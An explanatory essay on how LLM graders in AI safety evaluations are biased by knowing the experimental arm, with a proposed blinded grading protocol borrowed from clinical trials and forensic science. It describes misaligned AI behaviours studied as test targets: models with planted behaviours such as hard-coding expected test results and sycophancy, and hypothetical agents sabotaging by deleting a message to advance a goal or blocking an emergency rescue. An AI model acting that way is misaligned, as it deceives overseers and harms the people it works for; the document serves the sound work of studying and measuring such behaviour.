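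The grader that decides whether the investigator succeeded receives all the guesses and the true behaviour, which it needs as an answer key. Its prompt requires a guess to strongly imply the true behaviour and rules out vague observations. The prompt does not name the tools the investigator used. But the researchers asked the investigator to support its guesses with quotations and details of its tests, which may reveal the tools if the grader sees them.

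Even a blinded grader can be too generous. When a model tended to become peppier as a conversation went on, investigators often misread this as sycophancy. A strict grader would reject that guess, but a lenient one might accept it because both behaviors involve too much enthusiasm. Many chat models are somewhat sycophantic, so an investigator could list sycophancy for every model without learning anything about the one it is auditing.

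Ten guesses give a lenient grader ten chances to find a match. Suppose it has a 2% chance of accepting any one wrong guess, and that these errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of ten is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If the investigator really identifies the behaviour in 20% of runs, the measured success rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.18, or about 35%. With a 5% chance of error per guess, the measured rate would be 52%. These figures treat errors on separate guesses as independent, which is a simplification because the grader reads the whole list at once and gives a single verdict.

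Equal leniency toward every tool would inflate the rates and shrink the gaps between them. It could also favour tools with which the investigator submits more guesses. An investigator that submits ten guesses with one tool and six with another would have false-match rates of 18% and 11%, creating a difference of about 5.5 points between equally good tools. The prompt's stern wording could also make the grader reject correct but loosely phrased guesses.

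The paper does not appear to report a check of this grader against human verdicts. Another useful check would be to grade each list against the wrong model's behaviour. The main result probably still holds. The investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs with the best tool, which has the model continue many varied pieces of text, and in 35.5% with ordinary conversation alone. (Sheshadri and colleagues gave about 37% for ordinary conversation in their March 2026 announcement, before they retrained the models.) The grader's leniency would have to vary a great deal between tools to explain a gap of more than 20 points. It could more easily explain small differences, such as the five-point drop in success when the investigator was given Petri's transcripts.

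The third kind of grader judges whether a single piece of output from a tool is good evidence of the planted behaviour. It is told the true behaviour and which tool produced the output. Because the researchers were comparing tools, this also reveals the experimental arm. The grader is told the tool because one of its criteria is whether the output is unusual for that technique. But a grader that expects one technique to be more informative than another could score its output higher.

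Knowing the answer may matter more here, because the grader knows exactly what the behaviour is but is prompted to judge whether the output would help an auditor who has no idea. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity produced "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". That looks like an obvious lead to anyone who knows the answer, but the investigators who saw it mostly asked general questions about puzzles and code.

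Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where tools produce good evidence that investigators then fail to use. A grader who knows the answer could exaggerate this gap, because hindsight would make the evidence look better than it was. Their second measure avoids this problem by having a model read the output without the answer and make ten guesses. It is a better measure of how useful a tool would be to someone who didn't already know the answer.

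### The seed prompt in TASTE

*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, reports a direct test of hiding part of a grader's prompt. The paper's benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research to measure how well models predict which proposal experienced researchers prefer. The paper estimates that human experts would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

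A model wrote each proposal in response to a seed prompt, a short question such as why defences that do well in tests fail in real use. The human raters and the graders were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, in the same instructions. The researchers ran every comparison both with and without the seed prompt. This table gives the graders' accuracy for the five models the researchers analysed most closely.

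| Grader | Same prompt, shown | Same prompt, hidden | Different prompts, shown | Different prompts, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 31% | 47% | 69% | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 | 33% | 44% | 59% | 61% |
| Opus 5 | 22% | 39% | 52% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 28% | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Average | 29% | 47% | 59% | 59% |

Hiding the seed prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on average when both proposals answered the same prompt, but made no difference on average when they answered different prompts. This makes sense because a grader that sees a shared prompt can compare how well the proposals answer it, and it evidently did so despite being instructed not to.

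The graders' justifications often revealed the bias. Another model read them and found that the seed prompt had driven 42% of decisions on pairs with a shared prompt, compared with 5% on other pairs. Graders may be more likely to mention an answer's fit to the question than an author label, because fit is an acceptable reason to prefer an answer.

Only 18 pairs had a shared prompt, so a gain of 17 points is about three pairs. Across all 19 models, accuracy on these pairs rose for 16, fell for two (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5) and stayed the same for one. The models all judged the same pairs, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent gains would be. Hiding the prompt removed a misleading cue, but the five graders still reached only 47%, about what guessing would achieve.

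Less context does not always help. Baig and colleagues found that models did worse without the seed prompt when they scored one proposal at a time.

The finding is most relevant to Petri, whose seeds also describe what the test was looking for. If a grader receives them, telling it to disregard them may not be enough. But unlike an arm label, the seed prompt was the same for both proposals in a pair and did not indicate which was better.

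### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have graded the same safety transcripts twice, once with the arm revealed and once with it hidden. One may exist in an appendix or a developer's internal report, but there is none for the best-known tools. Bloom's researchers hid the arm in one test and named the target in another, but the tests measured different behaviours on different transcripts, so comparing them can't show the label's effect.

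The indirect evidence is enough to reject the assumption that graders ignore such information. Author labels, stated consequences, earlier scores and seed prompts have each changed some graders' verdicts on the same text. The risk is probably greatest on close calls, where the shifts were usually larger than on clear ones.

The measured effects on grading range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points, depending on the grader, the cue and the task, and they do not all run in the same direction. No standard correction would therefore be right for published differences where the grader knew which experimental arm it was scoring.

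The missing experiment would grade one set of transcripts with no label, with the true label and with a false one. It would take little new work, because Petri can rescore saved transcripts without rerunning the audits, and Bloom's researchers have already run its grading stage on its own. AuditBench offers 56 public models with known behaviours, along with the unaltered Llama for comparison.

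## Information a grader cannot do without

A grader cannot tell whether a summary contradicts an article it has not read, or whether an agent disobeyed instructions it has not seen. This is the best argument against withholding information from graders. Experiments support it well, though most of them tested factual accuracy and instruction following, not misalignment.

### What graders miss without the evidence

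In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the AI company Hosho, measured how much worse graders do when they lack the material an answer was supposed to respect. The researchers call such a grader "blind", meaning that it lacks evidence, not that it doesn't know which arm an answer came from, so "uninformed" is a clearer word.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the researchers added the passages, the grader pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

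The experiments used seven public datasets with existing labels or automatic checks. In the basic comparison, the same grader judged each output twice with the same rubric and settings, but only one prompt included the source material, such as a retrieved passage, a news article or the user's instructions. Any consistent difference between the verdicts must therefore come from that material.

The clearest result comes from testing three graders on 1,100 factual claims that people had checked against source documents. The graders' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it did far worse without the documents than Gemini did with them.

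If a grader has the same error rates in both arms of a comparison, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. For Gemini, this factor was 0.15 without the documents and 0.59 with them, so a true difference of ten percentage points would appear as 1.5 points without the documents and 5.9 points with them. A team that withheld evidence to prevent bias could therefore lose most of the effect it was looking for.

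Seeing the source did not always help graders. On summaries of long documents, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors that graders found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when they could see the English text. On one dataset of marked errors, the source raised that share from 65% to 91% under a loose rule for matching complaints to errors, but made no clear difference under a strict rule. The test of 1,100 claims required no such matching.

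### How much context, and which kind

Graders often needed only a small part of the source. When Kumar and colleagues gave the grader only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. Still, it suggests that a team can often hide most of a document without hiding the evidence the grader needs.

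Extra material can also do harm, even when accurate. The researchers had a grader look for errors in news summaries, with and without the original article and a correct human-written summary.

| Shown alongside the summary | Correct sentences flagged as wrong | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Correct reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
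| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the grader the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that were right, by 0.195. Adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain, probably because the grader treated facts missing from the reference as errors.

On questions with a single right answer, graders' balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the reference answer nor the background text, 0.852 with the text and 0.919 with the reference answer. This supports giving graders answer keys for such questions and withholding them for open-ended ones.

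When the researchers gave the grader an irrelevant passage, taken from a different question, it raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 when it had no source. It also found more of the real errors, but apparently only because it was flagging more of everything.

### Feedback from uninformed graders

Developers often pass a grader's comments back to a model so it can revise its work. Kumar and colleagues tested this practice on 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 checkable requirements, such as a word limit. A program rather than another grader counted how many requirements the revised responses met.

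The original responses met 84% of the requirements. After one round of feedback from a grader that had seen neither the instructions nor the requirements, compliance fell to 70%. The revisions fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the responses had met. Models told only to revise reached 87%, and those given feedback from an informed grader reached 88%. In a three-round test on 300 of the responses, compliance fell after each round of feedback from the uninformed grader, from 85% at the start to 68% at the end.

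Few real graders would know so little about the task. In a more realistic test, the grader saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if a developer had put those in a system prompt. Compliance still fell by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result.

Whether uninformed feedback is worse than no feedback depends on the task. On factual questions, it lowered accuracy by about 4 points, only slightly more than a bare instruction to revise did. On arithmetic, the bare instruction cut the share of correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while uninformed feedback cut it only to 85%.

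Kumar and colleagues deserve credit for reporting their failed predictions. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the thresholds set in advance and 50 went in the expected direction. Many of the failures were attempts to use cybernetics, the theory of control systems, to predict the size of effects. The predictions that uninformed graders would do worse mostly held. But the researchers had seen some of the data before they wrote their first prediction, and they kept the record in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet check it.

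### The context that safety verdicts need

None of these datasets tests for misaligned behaviour, but the same problem arises in tests that do. The reply "Yes, the second one would work better" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Graders of harmful compliance therefore see the user's request. The one used in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) rates how much a response would help someone trying to do what the request describes.

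The request can also bias the verdict, since a shocking question may make a vague answer look worse. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) addresses this by telling its grader to judge only the information in the response, "not the harmful intent expressed in the user request". This instruction may not be enough, since graders in the TASTE study were told not to judge how well proposals answered their prompts and still did so.

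Sometimes a grader needs more than the request to recognize a harmful answer. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that retrieve documents before answering, and a question may look innocent on its own. The grader receives the expected unsafe answer because it defines the harmful content to look for.

A grader judging an agent's actions also needs to know the agent's task and surroundings. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) counts opening an unrelated app as misaligned, but not a detour that the user's task plausibly requires. Khursheed and colleagues used a scenario in which an agent can enter a code that stops emergency services from rescuing someone. Their grader had to decide whether the agent meant to let the person die or thought the code would send help. The grader received the emails the agent had read because they are the best evidence of what the agent understood.

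A grader needs the system prompt to judge whether sabotage was unprompted. A grader also needs it to score two of the default dimensions on Petri's *Scorer* page, which cover obedience to a grossly inappropriate system prompt and putting the user's instructions above the developer's.

Some of the context given to graders is unnecessary. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a grader classifies each response as an answer or a refusal, and its prompt labels the request "harmful" or "benign". Whether a response is a refusal seldom depends on that label, and a program could use the label afterwards to check whether refusing was correct.

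| Information | Evidence for | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Harmful compliance, off-task actions | The type of test |
| System prompt | Unprompted sabotage, obedience to a harmful developer | The arm, if the prompts differ |
| Emails, files and tool results | What an agent knew and intended | The version of the scenario |
| Model's private reasoning | Intent, deception | The model's training or identity |
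| Expected unsafe answer | Disclosure of specific harmful content | What the researchers hoped to find |
| "Harmful" or "benign" label | Whether a refusal was correct | The expected verdict |
| Which option is the target's own | Self-preference | Possibly the target's identity |
| Name of the arm | Only whether a model followed its assigned condition | The arm |
| Earlier score | Nothing about the behaviour | Another grader's opinion |
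| Stated consequences of the verdict | Nothing about the behaviour | What is at stake |

Supplying the right context does not guarantee that a grader will use it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 graders on 194 prompts that mentioned recent slang or events. Short explanations of the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score by only 0.06. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", graders changed about 5% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of prompts, though more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions.

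The graders adapted more than twice as well when the researchers called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". The graders could evidently apply the definitions, but what they had learned about safety interfered. The same might happen when a system prompt permits something a grader would normally label unsafe.

### When the system prompt also reveals the arm

A team can usually give the grader the evidence it needs without revealing which arm a response came from. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives its grader the task and a reference solution but not the name of whoever wrote the answer. If a fine-tuned model and its baseline share a system prompt, the grader can read the whole prompt without learning from it which model wrote the response. When the system prompt is what differs between the arms, however, showing it to the grader can reveal the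 arm.

Suppose an AI agent sorts a manager's email, and researchers want to know whether giving it a goal leads to unprompted sabotage. In both arms, the system prompt allows the agent to delete spam. In the treatment arm, it also contains the sentence "Your goal is to see Project Alder completed." In some runs, the agent deletes a message from the finance department that recommends cancelling the project.

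The grader needs the rule about spam to detect that the agent exceeded its authority. It doesn't need the goal, because having a goal doesn't permit the agent to delete that message. The goal sentence is therefore only a cue, and the researchers can hide it.

But if the extra sentence is "Delete any message that could delay Project Alder," an agent that deletes the finance message is following an instruction. Its conduct may still be harmful, but it is not unprompted, and the grader can't know this without seeing the sentence.

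**Redacting the lines that differ** between the arms works well for the goal sentence. Gupta and colleagues hid the system prompt in this way when they tested Bloom on model organisms, because a model that flatters on instruction still counts as flattering. Both arms should contain the same placeholder, or the gap will reveal the arm. Researchers should also check whether the agent quotes the hidden line in its reasoning.

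Redacting an order would create a bias. Suppose each arm has 100 runs. The agent deletes the finance message in 30 treatment runs, always because of the order, and in no baseline runs. The true rate of unprompted sabotage is zero in both arms, but a grader that cannot see the order would probably flag all 30 deletions. Its specificity would be 0.70 in the treatment arm and 1 in the baseline, and the study would report a false difference of 30 percentage points.

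Someone other than the grader could extract the relevant instruction and state, in the same neutral form for both arms, whether the agent had permission to delete the message. Forensic laboratories sometimes divide their work this way. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), on investigating suspicious deaths in hospitals, recommends that a case manager control what the examiners learn. For example, a toxicologist needs the specimen but not the names of the staff who had access to the patient.

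A statement about permission will still differ between the arms if one contains an order, but it reveals less than the full prompt. The main risk is that the summary leaves out something important. When Kumar and colleagues had a grader restate long documents before judging summaries of them, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. Short verbatim excerpts had preserved nearly all of the recall, so copying the relevant sentence is probably better unless its wording reveals the arm. Researchers can prepare the excerpts before they run the agent, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

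Scoring can be split into two stages. In the first, the grader reads the transcript without the system prompt and records what the agent did, such as deleting a message from the finance department. In a second call, the grader receives the prompt and judges only whether the agent had permission. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) likewise recommends controlling the order in which examiners receive information.

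Grading in two stages limits how much knowledge of the arm can bias the result. If the first stage records deletions in 5% of transcripts in each arm, a biased second stage can create a difference of at most five percentage points, because it cannot add new cases. But some violations look innocent without the system prompt, such as emailing a report to a recipient the prompt prohibits. So the first stage must record every action of the relevant kind, even those that look innocent.

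Researchers can sometimes avoid the conflict by defining the behaviour more narrowly. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 test scenarios, including the goals and instructions in the system prompt. Its graders received a description of the exact act to look for, such as suppressing a particular message, instead of a general definition of unsanctioned behaviour. A grader can check for that act without knowing the agent's goal, because the researchers decide in advance whether the act would be unsanctioned. However, a grader with such a narrow description will miss sabotage that nobody anticipated.

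No one seems to have compared these methods on the same transcripts. A narrow definition is simplest when researchers know which act they are looking for. If they don't, they can redact lines that could not change the correct verdict and extract lines that could. Two-stage scoring takes more work, but it suits long system prompts in which permission depends on several instructions.

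## A grading protocol and the evidence for each step

A small team can grade a safety study without telling the grader which arm each item came from, then check whether the arms stayed hidden and how much the remaining error matters. Nobody has tested the whole procedure. Experiments on language models support some of its steps and clinical trials support others, while a few rest only on analogy with medicine or forensic science.

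### The study and its costs

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on careless financial advice and wants to know whether it now gives harmful advice on other subjects. The team asks the fine-tuned model and the baseline the same 200 questions, once each, for 200 transcripts per arm. A grader scores each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and a score of 7 or more counts as a flag. All results given for this study are invented.

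Running the grader is cheap. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders, and the most expensive cost $5 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). At that price, one pass over 400 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each costs $10, plus a little for the grader's output. For 400 agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens each, the input would cost $200 per pass. The human cost below assumes five minutes per transcript.

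| Step | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what counts as evidence | Measured on language models (graders need the evidence); analogy only for deciding in advance | Half a day |
| 2. Remove names and labels, pool the arms, shuffle | Measured on language models for author labels; clinical evidence for arms | Two or three hours |
| 3. Score and lock | Measured on language models for locked evidence; analogy only for locked scores | $10 |
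| 4. Reveal reference material and record changes | Analogy only | $2 |
| 5. Rescore with true, flipped and placebo labels | Measured on language models | About $50 |
| 6. Try wrong answer keys | Measured on language models | $2 and an hour |
| 7. Have blinded people rate a sample from each arm | Clinical evidence | 25 hours |
| 8. Have a separate model guess the arm | Analogy only | $10 |

### Deciding what counts, then hiding the arm

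Cochrane uses RoB 2 to judge the risk of bias in randomised trials. The tool's section on outcome measurement covers whether the measure is appropriate, whether it could differ between groups, who the assessor is, whether the assessor is blinded, and whether knowing the treatment would be likely to influence the assessment. If an assessor who knows the treatment has to use judgement, the reviewer must record at least "some concerns". This rule usually doesn't apply to deaths or automated tests. By the same standard, an unblinded grader assessing harmful advice would raise at least some concerns, but a program that checks whether a file still exists would not.

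The second matter is easy to overlook in AI evaluations. Cochrane gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug have more brain scans, which reveal more symptomless tumours, even though the drug doesn't cause tumours. Similarly, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the fine-tuned model has more chances to record misbehaviour. The team in the example avoids this by collecting one reply per question from each model.

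Before any grading, the team lists everything that could go into the grader's prompt and labels each item as evidence or cue. The user's question and the system prompt, which is the same in both arms, are evidence. The model's name and the fine-tuning data are cues. The team writes an answer key for 40 questions about physical hazards, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The team also sets the cut-off of 7, the main comparison and the rule for discarding broken transcripts.

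Evidence from medical trials supports writing these decisions down. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a study in which 62% of 102 trials had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome between protocol and publication. A team that chose its cut-off after seeing the scores could create a difference between arms even with a blinded grader.

Someone who does no grading then removes the names and labels, gives each transcript its own random code and keeps the list that links codes to arms. If all the fine-tuned transcripts shared the code A, one revealing transcript could show the grader which arm the rest belong to. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes the same risk for patients in trials. A text search for model names and phrases such as "my fine-tuning" catches the most obvious leaks.

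Shuffling matters less for a language model that grades one transcript per call than for a person, because the model retains nothing from earlier transcripts. But a provider might update a hosted model partway through grading, and if all the baseline transcripts went first, the update would mainly affect one arm.

### Locked scores and staged unmasking

The grader scores all 400 transcripts without the answer key, and the team saves the scores in a file that nobody can alter. The grader receives the key for the 40 hazard questions only after that. This order comes from forensic science, where it is called linear sequential unmasking. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the procedure for fingerprints. The examiner first records the features of the crime-scene print without seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then compares the two prints, makes only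 permitted changes to this record, and documents each one.

The FBI moved towards this approach partly because it had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an official investigation found that circular reasoning had played a role. Once examiners have seen the suspect's print, they can start to find its features in the blurred one.

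An expanded version of the method also sets the order in which an examiner sees all other information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information comes first. For an AI agent, the grader would probably see the log of its actions, then its private reasoning, and last any part of the system prompt that might reveal the experimental arm.

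The evidence for this step comes only from an analogy with forensic science. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines found confirmation bias. That is good evidence that the problem exists in people, but it does not show that staged unmasking solves it. Nobody seems to have tested the method on graders of safety transcripts.

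The second assessment also has to work differently when the grader is a language model. Tapwal and colleagues' graders changed most of their verdicts when they could reconsider. A grader that sees its own first score may instead anchor on it. The team can avoid both problems by running the second assessment as a fresh call that includes the key but not the first score, and having a program record the differences.

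In the example, the grader flags 31 fine-tuned transcripts and 16 baseline ones in its locked scores. With the key, it flags four more fine-tuned transcripts and clears one, bringing the total to 34. It also flags one more baseline transcript and clears one, so that total stays at 16. The team had decided in advance to use the verdicts with the key as the main result, and it reports both sets. The difference between the arms is 7.5 percentage points before the key and 9.0 after it (95% interval 2.6 to 15.4, p = 0.007).

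### Testing the grader with false labels and wrong keys

The team next repeats the grading with true, flipped and placebo labels attached. Tapwal and colleagues used the same three conditions for author labels. Here, the true labels are "baseline model" and "model fine-tuned on harmful advice", and the placebo is "batch 7, format check passed". Another run without labels shows how much the verdicts vary by chance.

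| Labels shown to the grader | Fine-tuned flagged | Baseline flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main result) | 34 | 16 | 9.0 |
| None, repeated | 33 | 17 | 8.0 |
| Placebo | 35 | 17 | 9.0 |
| True | 41 | 14 | 13.5 |
| Flipped | 30 | 22 | 4.0 |

This grader responds to what the labels mean. The placebo has no clear effect, but across all 400 transcripts the grader flags 63 replies with the label that mentions harmful advice and 44 with the label "baseline model". An unblinded study would have reported a difference of 13.5 points, which is 50% larger than the blinded result. If a real team published a table like this, it would also provide the missing experiment on arm labels.

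If the transcripts are long, the team might rescore only a subsample. But with 100 transcripts, at least six verdicts would have to change, all in the same direction, for the shift to be statistically significant, so a label effect of three or four percentage points would usually go undetected. For transcripts of ordinary length, rescoring all of them is worth the extra few dollars.

The repeated run cannot replace the label test, because a grader can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability above 0.95 when it graded the same pairs of answers again, yet it favoured one position on the page in about 62% of its verdicts.

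The team also uses wrong answer keys to test whether the grader uses the key, and whether it does so only where it should. For the 80 replies to hazard questions, the team reverses the key so that it lists the safe product as the dangerous one. Harmfulness scores should then change, but scores for other qualities, such as whether the reply admits uncertainty, should not. Lee and colleagues found that some graders overrule a false key while others follow it almost without exception.

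The two arms need separate results here too. If the grader followed the reversed key for 36 of the 40 baseline replies but only 29 of the 40 fine-tuned ones, it would be applying the key unevenly. The fine-tuned model might state its advice so confidently that the grader followed it instead of the key. With so few replies, the gap could be chance (p = 0.045), but it would justify reading the 11 fine-tuned replies for which the grader didn't follow the key.

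Free software from the think tank RAND can run some of these checks. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which generates configurable tests for a given combination of grader and rubric. The tests cover situations where ambiguous content may make grades unreliable. The published description does not mention arm labels, so a team would probably have to add those itself.

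Teams should run the tests on their own material, because a grader's performance on other material is a weak guide to how well it will grade theirs. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 graders on one benchmark and twentieth on another.

### Blinded human raters

Clinical trials often use blinded endpoint adjudication, in which a committee of experts assesses outcomes without knowing which treatment each patient received. In *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) measured what this achieved in a Dutch trial comparing a clot-removal procedure with usual care in 500 stroke patients. A research nurse interviewed every patient by telephone and scored disability on a seven-point scale. Nobody had told the nurse which patients had received the procedure, but patients could reveal it. Two neurologists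 then scored masked reports of each interview, and a third settled disagreements.

The committee's final score differed from the nurse's for 53 patients, or 10.6%. These differences were about as common among treated patients (10.3%) as among controls (10.9%). The treatment's odds ratio was 1.60 by the nurse's scores and 1.67 by the committee's, so using the committee's scores barely changed the estimated treatment effect.

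Other trials support this finding. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* analyses the ADVANCE trial of diabetes treatments, in which a committee confirmed a major event in only 85% of the patients for whom local doctors had reported one. Yet the estimated benefit of lowering blood pressure hardly changed, from an 8% reduction in risk to 9%. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* reports a similar result for a stroke-prevention trial of 4,881 patients, and attributes it to good masking and training.

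Adjudication seems to matter more when the first assessor knows the treatment. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* cites a review that found weak evidence of this (p = 0.07). In another clot-removal trial that van der Ende and colleagues discuss, local assessors misclassified 32% of patients and found a larger treatment effect than the central reviewers did. For an AI study, this suggests hiding the arm from the grader first. Human raters can then measure any error that still differs between the arms.

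In the example, two people independently rate 150 transcripts in random order: all 50 that the grader flagged, plus 50 unflagged ones from each arm. They don't know which arm a transcript came from or how the grader scored it. They read the transcripts themselves because a summary by the grader could pass on its errors. The neurologists faced a similar risk because they depended on the nurse's notes. A third person settles disagreements without seeing the earlier ratings. In the Dutch trial, the third neurologist did see them.

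The raters confirm 28 of the 34 flags in the fine-tuned arm and 13 of the 16 in the baseline arm. They also find one missed case among the 50 unflagged transcripts from each arm. Scaling those up to all the unflagged transcripts gives

fine-tuned: (28 + 166 × 1/50) / 200 = 15.7%

baseline: (13 + 184 × 1/50) / 200 = 8.3%

The estimated difference falls from 9.0 points to 7.3, and its interval runs from just below zero to about 15. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from the missed cases, because each one in the sample represents more than three in the arm. If the result matters, the best use of further effort is to rate the other 250 unflagged transcripts. That would take two people about 42 hours, which is feasible for a study of this size but not for one with 10,000 transcripts.

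The team should report agreement between the grader and the human raters as Cohen's kappa, separately for each arm. Norman and colleagues recommend this measure, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which the grader and the raters match, would be a poor summary because harmful replies are rare. A grader that never flagged anything would still agree with the raters on about 88% of all transcripts. On one common benchmark, a grader with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48.

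### Guessing the arm

Removing labels may not hide the arm. To test this, the team gives a separate model the same prompt content that the grader received, along with a few labelled examples from each arm, and has it guess which arm each transcript came from. The guess should be made in a separate call so that it cannot affect the score. The examples make the test stricter, since the grader has never seen labelled transcripts.

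| Guess | Fine-tuned arm | Baseline arm |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine-tuned" | 96 | 70 |
| "Baseline" | 54 | 80 |
| "Don't know" | 50 | 50 |

Clinical researchers often summarise such guesses with Bang's blinding index, which is calculated separately for each arm:

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses, including "don't know"

An index of 0 is consistent with random guessing, 1 means that every guess was right, and −1 means that every guess was wrong. The fine-tuned arm has an index of (96 − 54)/200 = 0.21 (interval 0.09 to 0.33), and the baseline arm has an index of (80 − 70)/200 = 0.05 (interval −0.07 to 0.17). Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, mention cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.3 but call them ad hoc and advise against relying on them.

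The index for one arm can mislead on its own. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, an index of −0.81. Nearly everyone held the same belief, so it could hardly have explained a difference between the groups. The sum of the two indices, 0.19, reflects this much better than either index alone. In the example the sum is 0.26 (0.09 to 0.43), so the guesser can tell the arms apart to some extent.

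Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, prefer to compare how often each group guesses "treatment", and would not offer a "don't know" option. At two hospitals in one trial, 29% and 72% of patients chose "don't know", probably because staff asked the question differently. How often a model answers "don't know" will also depend on the prompt, so a forced choice is probably better for a new study. If the "don't know" answers in the example are split equally, Petroff and colleagues' index is 0.13.

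Sometimes the content reveals the arm. In a drug trial, a patient with a dry mouth may realise that she got the drug, and a patient who recovers may assume so. In a safety study, harmful advice is both the outcome and a clue to the arm. Suppose a guesser said "fine-tuned" whenever the grader had flagged a reply and guessed at random otherwise. The guesser's expected index would be 0.17 in the fine-tuned arm and −0.08 in the baseline arm. The sum, 0.09, equals the measured difference between the arms, and it would appear even if the grader had made no errors.

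This problem is one reason the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* leaves guessing tests off its checklist. Assessors often know how a patient fared, so a correct guess may show only that the treatment worked. Van der Ende and colleagues still recommend the test for assessors whose blinding is incomplete. Safety researchers can reduce the problem by repeating the calculation on unflagged transcripts, which is rarely as easy for clinical researchers to do.

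| Guess, unflagged transcripts only | Fine-tuned arm | Baseline arm |
|---|---|---|
| "Fine-tuned" | 68 | 58 |
| "Baseline" | 51 | 78 |
| "Don't know" | 47 | 48 |
| Bang's index | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The sum falls only from 0.26 to 0.21, so most of the clue comes from something other than flagged behaviour, probably style. The team could have another model rewrite every reply in a uniform style, as Chae and colleagues did with research proposals, and grade the results again, though rewriting might also soften the harmful advice.

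Even a guess based on style does not prove bias, because a grader may recognise the fine-tuned model without scoring it differently. The human ratings are a better test because they directly measure the grader's errors in each arm, so a high index is mainly a reason to collect more human ratings.

### How much grader error would erase the result

A tipping-point calculation finds how large an error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If both arms truly misbehaved equally often and the grader's sensitivity was the same in both, the misclassification formula leaves only the change in specificity:

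drop in specificity needed = observed difference / (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 8%, the drop would have to be 9.8 points (0.09/0.92) to produce the whole difference, which means about 18 of the fine-tuned model's 34 flags would have to be extra false alarms. A drop of only 3.5 points would be enough to make the difference statistically insignificant. That drop would add six false alarms among roughly 170 harmless replies, and removing six flags from the fine-tuned model's total raises the p-value to 0.055.

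The human ratings imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.6% in the fine-tuned arm (6 of roughly 169 harmless replies) and 1.6% in the baseline arm (3 of 183). The difference is 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 5.3. Extra false alarms in the fine-tuned arm are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could be the reason it is statistically significant.

Missed cases are harder to rule out. With no false alarms, a change in sensitivity could produce the result only if the grader caught harmful replies from the baseline less than half as often as those from the fine-tuned model. So large a difference is possible, because one missed case in a sample of 50 is compatible with about 20 among all 184 unflagged baseline replies, in which case the grader would have caught only 13 of 33 harmful replies. This is another reason to rate more unflagged transcripts.

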